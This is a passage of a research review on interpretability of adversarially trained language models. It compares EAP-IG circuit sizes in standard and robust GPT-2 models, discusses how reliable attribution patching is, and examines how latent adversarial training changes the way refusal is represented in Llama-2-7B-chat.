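A circuit of 512 connections recovers more of the standard model's behaviour than of the robust model's, but at 2,000 connections the order is reversed. The large differences in circuit size arise partly because the standard model's scores rise little between 1,000 and 8,000 connections. At 1,000, the robust model is only 4 points ahead, but that puts it just above the 90% threshold, while the standard model is 3 points short and needs thousands more connections to reach it.

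The robust model's score also drops from 97% to 92% as the circuit grows from 2,000 to 4,000 connections. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found much larger swings on single prompts. To reduce this noise, they judge a circuit size by the worst score at that size or any larger one. Under their rule, the table's circuit sizes for reaching 90% stay the same, but the robust model's size for reaching 95% rises from 2,000 to 8,000 connections, which shrinks its advantage over the standard model from eightfold to twofold.

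Elimadi also calculated the area under each model's faithfulness curve, which was 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the robust one. This favours the standard model, but the area doesn't measure how large a good circuit must be, because it is calculated on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1 connection to 2 counts as much as the step from 8,000 to 16,000. With 64 connections or fewer, both models had negative scores, meaning that their circuits favoured the wrong name even more than the corrupted prompt did. This is probably because ranking by absolute score includes connections that work against the right answer.

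Networks can also have backup components that take over when a researcher removes another component, making the removed one look unimportant. Elimadi looked for these backups by removing components together. With the resulting circuits of 10 to 14 heads and MLPs, the standard model again had the larger area. But these circuits were far below 85% faithfulness, so they don't establish whether backups affect the comparison at 90% or 95%.

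### How far to trust the circuit sizes

Elimadi ran the circuit search only once per model, on one sample of 200 prompts. This matters because EAP-IG can give unstable results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled the prompts 100 times for GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. On average, two circuits for the same task shared only 56% of the connections that appeared in either. They tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

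A search could find different connections each time but still need about the same number, so Elimadi's circuit sizes may be more reliable than the circuits themselves. The agreement among the robust models is also reassuring, but all six trained on the first corpus are compared with the same standard model. If that model's training run produced an unusually large circuit, it would affect all six comparisons. The FineWeb pair is the most valuable replication because it has its own standard model.

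The mix of prompt templates also makes the connection counts harder to interpret. Half of Elimadi's IOI prompts had the order "Mary and John … John gave", and half had "John and Mary … John gave". Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small uses different circuits for different sentence templates, even when people would consider the task the same. The standard model's 4,000 connections might therefore include separate circuits for the two templates, while the robust model might share more connections between them. Such sharing would be a real simplification, and measuring each template separately would test for it.

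Smaller circuits don't always mean that a model has found one general method, though. Wu and colleagues also examined models trained to have mostly zero weights, which tend to have compact circuits, and found that they still used different circuits for different templates.

Equally accurate models can also differ in how strongly they favor the right name. Calculating circuit faithfulness involves dividing by the change in the full model's output between the clean and corrupted prompts, so a small change can make a circuit look unfaithful. Wu and colleagues found that circuits of a given size tended to score worse on prompts where this change was small. If the size of the change differs between the standard and robust models, some of the gap in circuit size could come from the division. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists the many ways researchers have overwritten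 the rest of a model, such as with zeros, averages or values from another prompt, and warns that faithfulness scores also depend on the method.

The most important doubt concerns the circuit finder itself. EAP-IG estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, and such estimates go wrong where the model's response curves. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied plain attribution patching, which uses the gradient at a single point. If $\delta$ is the change in a component's activation, $M$ is the model's output score and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, the true effect is

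$$\Delta M\approx\nabla M\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

Plain attribution patching keeps only the first term. If that term is 1 and $\delta^\top H\delta$ is −1, the estimated effect is twice the real one. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the later parts of the network respond to the change. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, one attention head ranked 7th in true importance but 27th by attribution patching.

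The errors can be large for connections. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with true effects and found an $R^2$ of only 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line fit. One cause, described in *AtP* (2024), is that attention's softmax function goes flat when a head attends almost entirely to one token. The gradient is then close to zero, even if a larger change would redirect the head's attention.

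Adversarial training penalises sharp responses to small changes, and in image models it made gradients change less between an image and the decision boundary. If it has a similar effect on GPT-2, EAP-IG will rank the robust model's connections more accurately than the standard model's. The search would then find a smaller circuit in the robust model even if the smallest possible circuits were the same size. EAP-IG also follows a path through embeddings that match no token, which adds to this concern because only the robust model has trained on anything like them. This explanation is an inference, because none of these papers tested circuit finders on adversarially trained models.

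The standard model's scores suggest that some important connections may be ranked below the top 8,000. The model gains 4 points between 1,000 and 8,000 connections, then 7 points between 8,000 and 16,000. If the ranking were accurate and the connections acted independently, later connections would add less than earlier ones. But connections also interact, which could also explain the larger gain. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) points out that accurate scores for individual components do not guarantee a faithful circuit when many change together.

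Averaging over several points reduces the error. Zhang and Wang found that integrated gradients, calculated separately for each head at ten points, cut the error on the most important heads from 18% to 3% in GPT-2 Small. Elimadi used a version that needs less compute, with five points and one shared path for all connections, so more error probably remained. Elimadi also tried a second circuit finder, EAP-GP, which could have provided an independent check, but it did badly on both models, possibly because of a bug.

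A better check would measure each connection's effect exactly, by overwriting the connection and rerunning the model. With two runs per connection per prompt, 200 prompts would take about 13 million runs for each model. This is feasible for a model as small as GPT-2 Small, and Méloux and colleagues have already made such measurements on it. If the standard model still needed several times as many connections as the robust model under an exact ranking, the evidence that robust models have simpler circuits would be much stronger.

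Adversarial robustness might help an auditor even if it doesn't make a model's computation simpler. Researchers rely on gradient-based methods because exact measurements take too much compute on large models, so a robust model whose circuits these methods can find would be easier to study in practice.

### How a chat model represents refusal

Adversarial training can also alter activations inside the model instead of token embeddings. In latent adversarial training, $f$ stands for the first few layers and $g$ for the rest, and the model trains on

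$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The perturbation $\delta_i$ acts on the early layers' output, which may be closer to the meaning of the text than the embeddings are.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) examines how adversarial training affects the way a chat model represents harmful requests. It compares Llama-2-7B-chat, Meta's 2023 model, with two further-trained versions. One was trained against perturbations of its embeddings and the other against perturbations at its fourth layer.

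They paired 100 harmful instructions with 100 harmless ones and, within each pair, subtracted the activations for one instruction from those for the other. They then used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the direction that accounted for the most variation in these differences, then the direction that accounted for the most of what was left, and so on. The table shows the percentage of the variation that each of the first two directions accounted for.

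| Version | First direction | Second direction | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49.4 | 4.8 | 54.2 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 43.8 | 4.8 | 48.6 |
| Perturbed fourth layer | 54 | 20 | 74 |

After latent adversarial training, two directions captured about 74% of the variation. Abbas and colleagues had expected the noise to spread refusal over more directions. Extra training alone probably doesn't explain the increased concentration, because the version with perturbed embeddings also had extra training and became slightly less concentrated.

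At the same time, plots of the activations at several layers seemed to show more overlap between harmful and harmless instructions after latent adversarial training. This is compatible with the SVD result, because a few directions can explain most of the variation in the differences between paired instructions without reliably separating harmful from harmless. For example, suppose the activations in four harmful-harmless pairs differ only along one direction, by +3, −2, +1 and −1. That direction explains all the variation in the differences, but it doesn't separate the two groups, because the harmful instruction has the higher value in only half the pairs.

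It is also unclear how much of the variation concerns refusal. One pair of examples consists of a harmful request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities and a harmless request for tips on staying healthy. These differ in topic as well as harm, and Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly what the directions mean. Harmful and harmless prompts on the same topics would make a cleaner comparison.

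A representation with two main directions also does not imply a mechanism with two parts. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients to search for refusal directions and found several that work independently, as well as cones of directions that affect refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that a single direction does not fully explain refusal.

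The version with perturbed embeddings is the closest match to Elimadi's robust GPT-2, but its representation of these prompts did not become more concentrated. The two results are compatible, since the GPT-2 study examined ordinary text and this one examined a narrow contrast between two kinds of request. Still, the result suggests that where training adds noise affects the model's internals. Elimadi's findings may therefore not apply to latent adversarial training, nor the refusal result to training on perturbed embeddings.

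### Evidence from larger models

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparison of SAE features or circuits in standard and adversarially trained language models larger than GPT-2 Small. Studies of larger models have compared other training methods.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) examined refusal in four families of models after several kinds of safety training. It used steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In nearly all cases, a refusal vector taken from a model before the safety training still worked afterwards. The exception was a method that amplified the vector during training. Ordinary safety training therefore often leaves this part of the representation in place, so further training doesn't always cause changes like those that Abbas and colleagues found.

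*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares refusal circuits in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B after three kinds of training. Training on written reasoning about safety produced a distinct kind of refusal computation in all three models. None of the methods was adversarial training, but the study shows that researchers can compare how training methods affect circuits in models about 70 times the size of GPT-2 Small.

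*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* followed circuits in standard models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found broadly consistent mechanisms, which gives some reason to expect circuit findings from small models to be relevant to larger ones. But a larger model may respond differently to adversarial training, especially if it has more spare capacity. In small image networks, spare capacity determined whether adversarial training removed features or added them.
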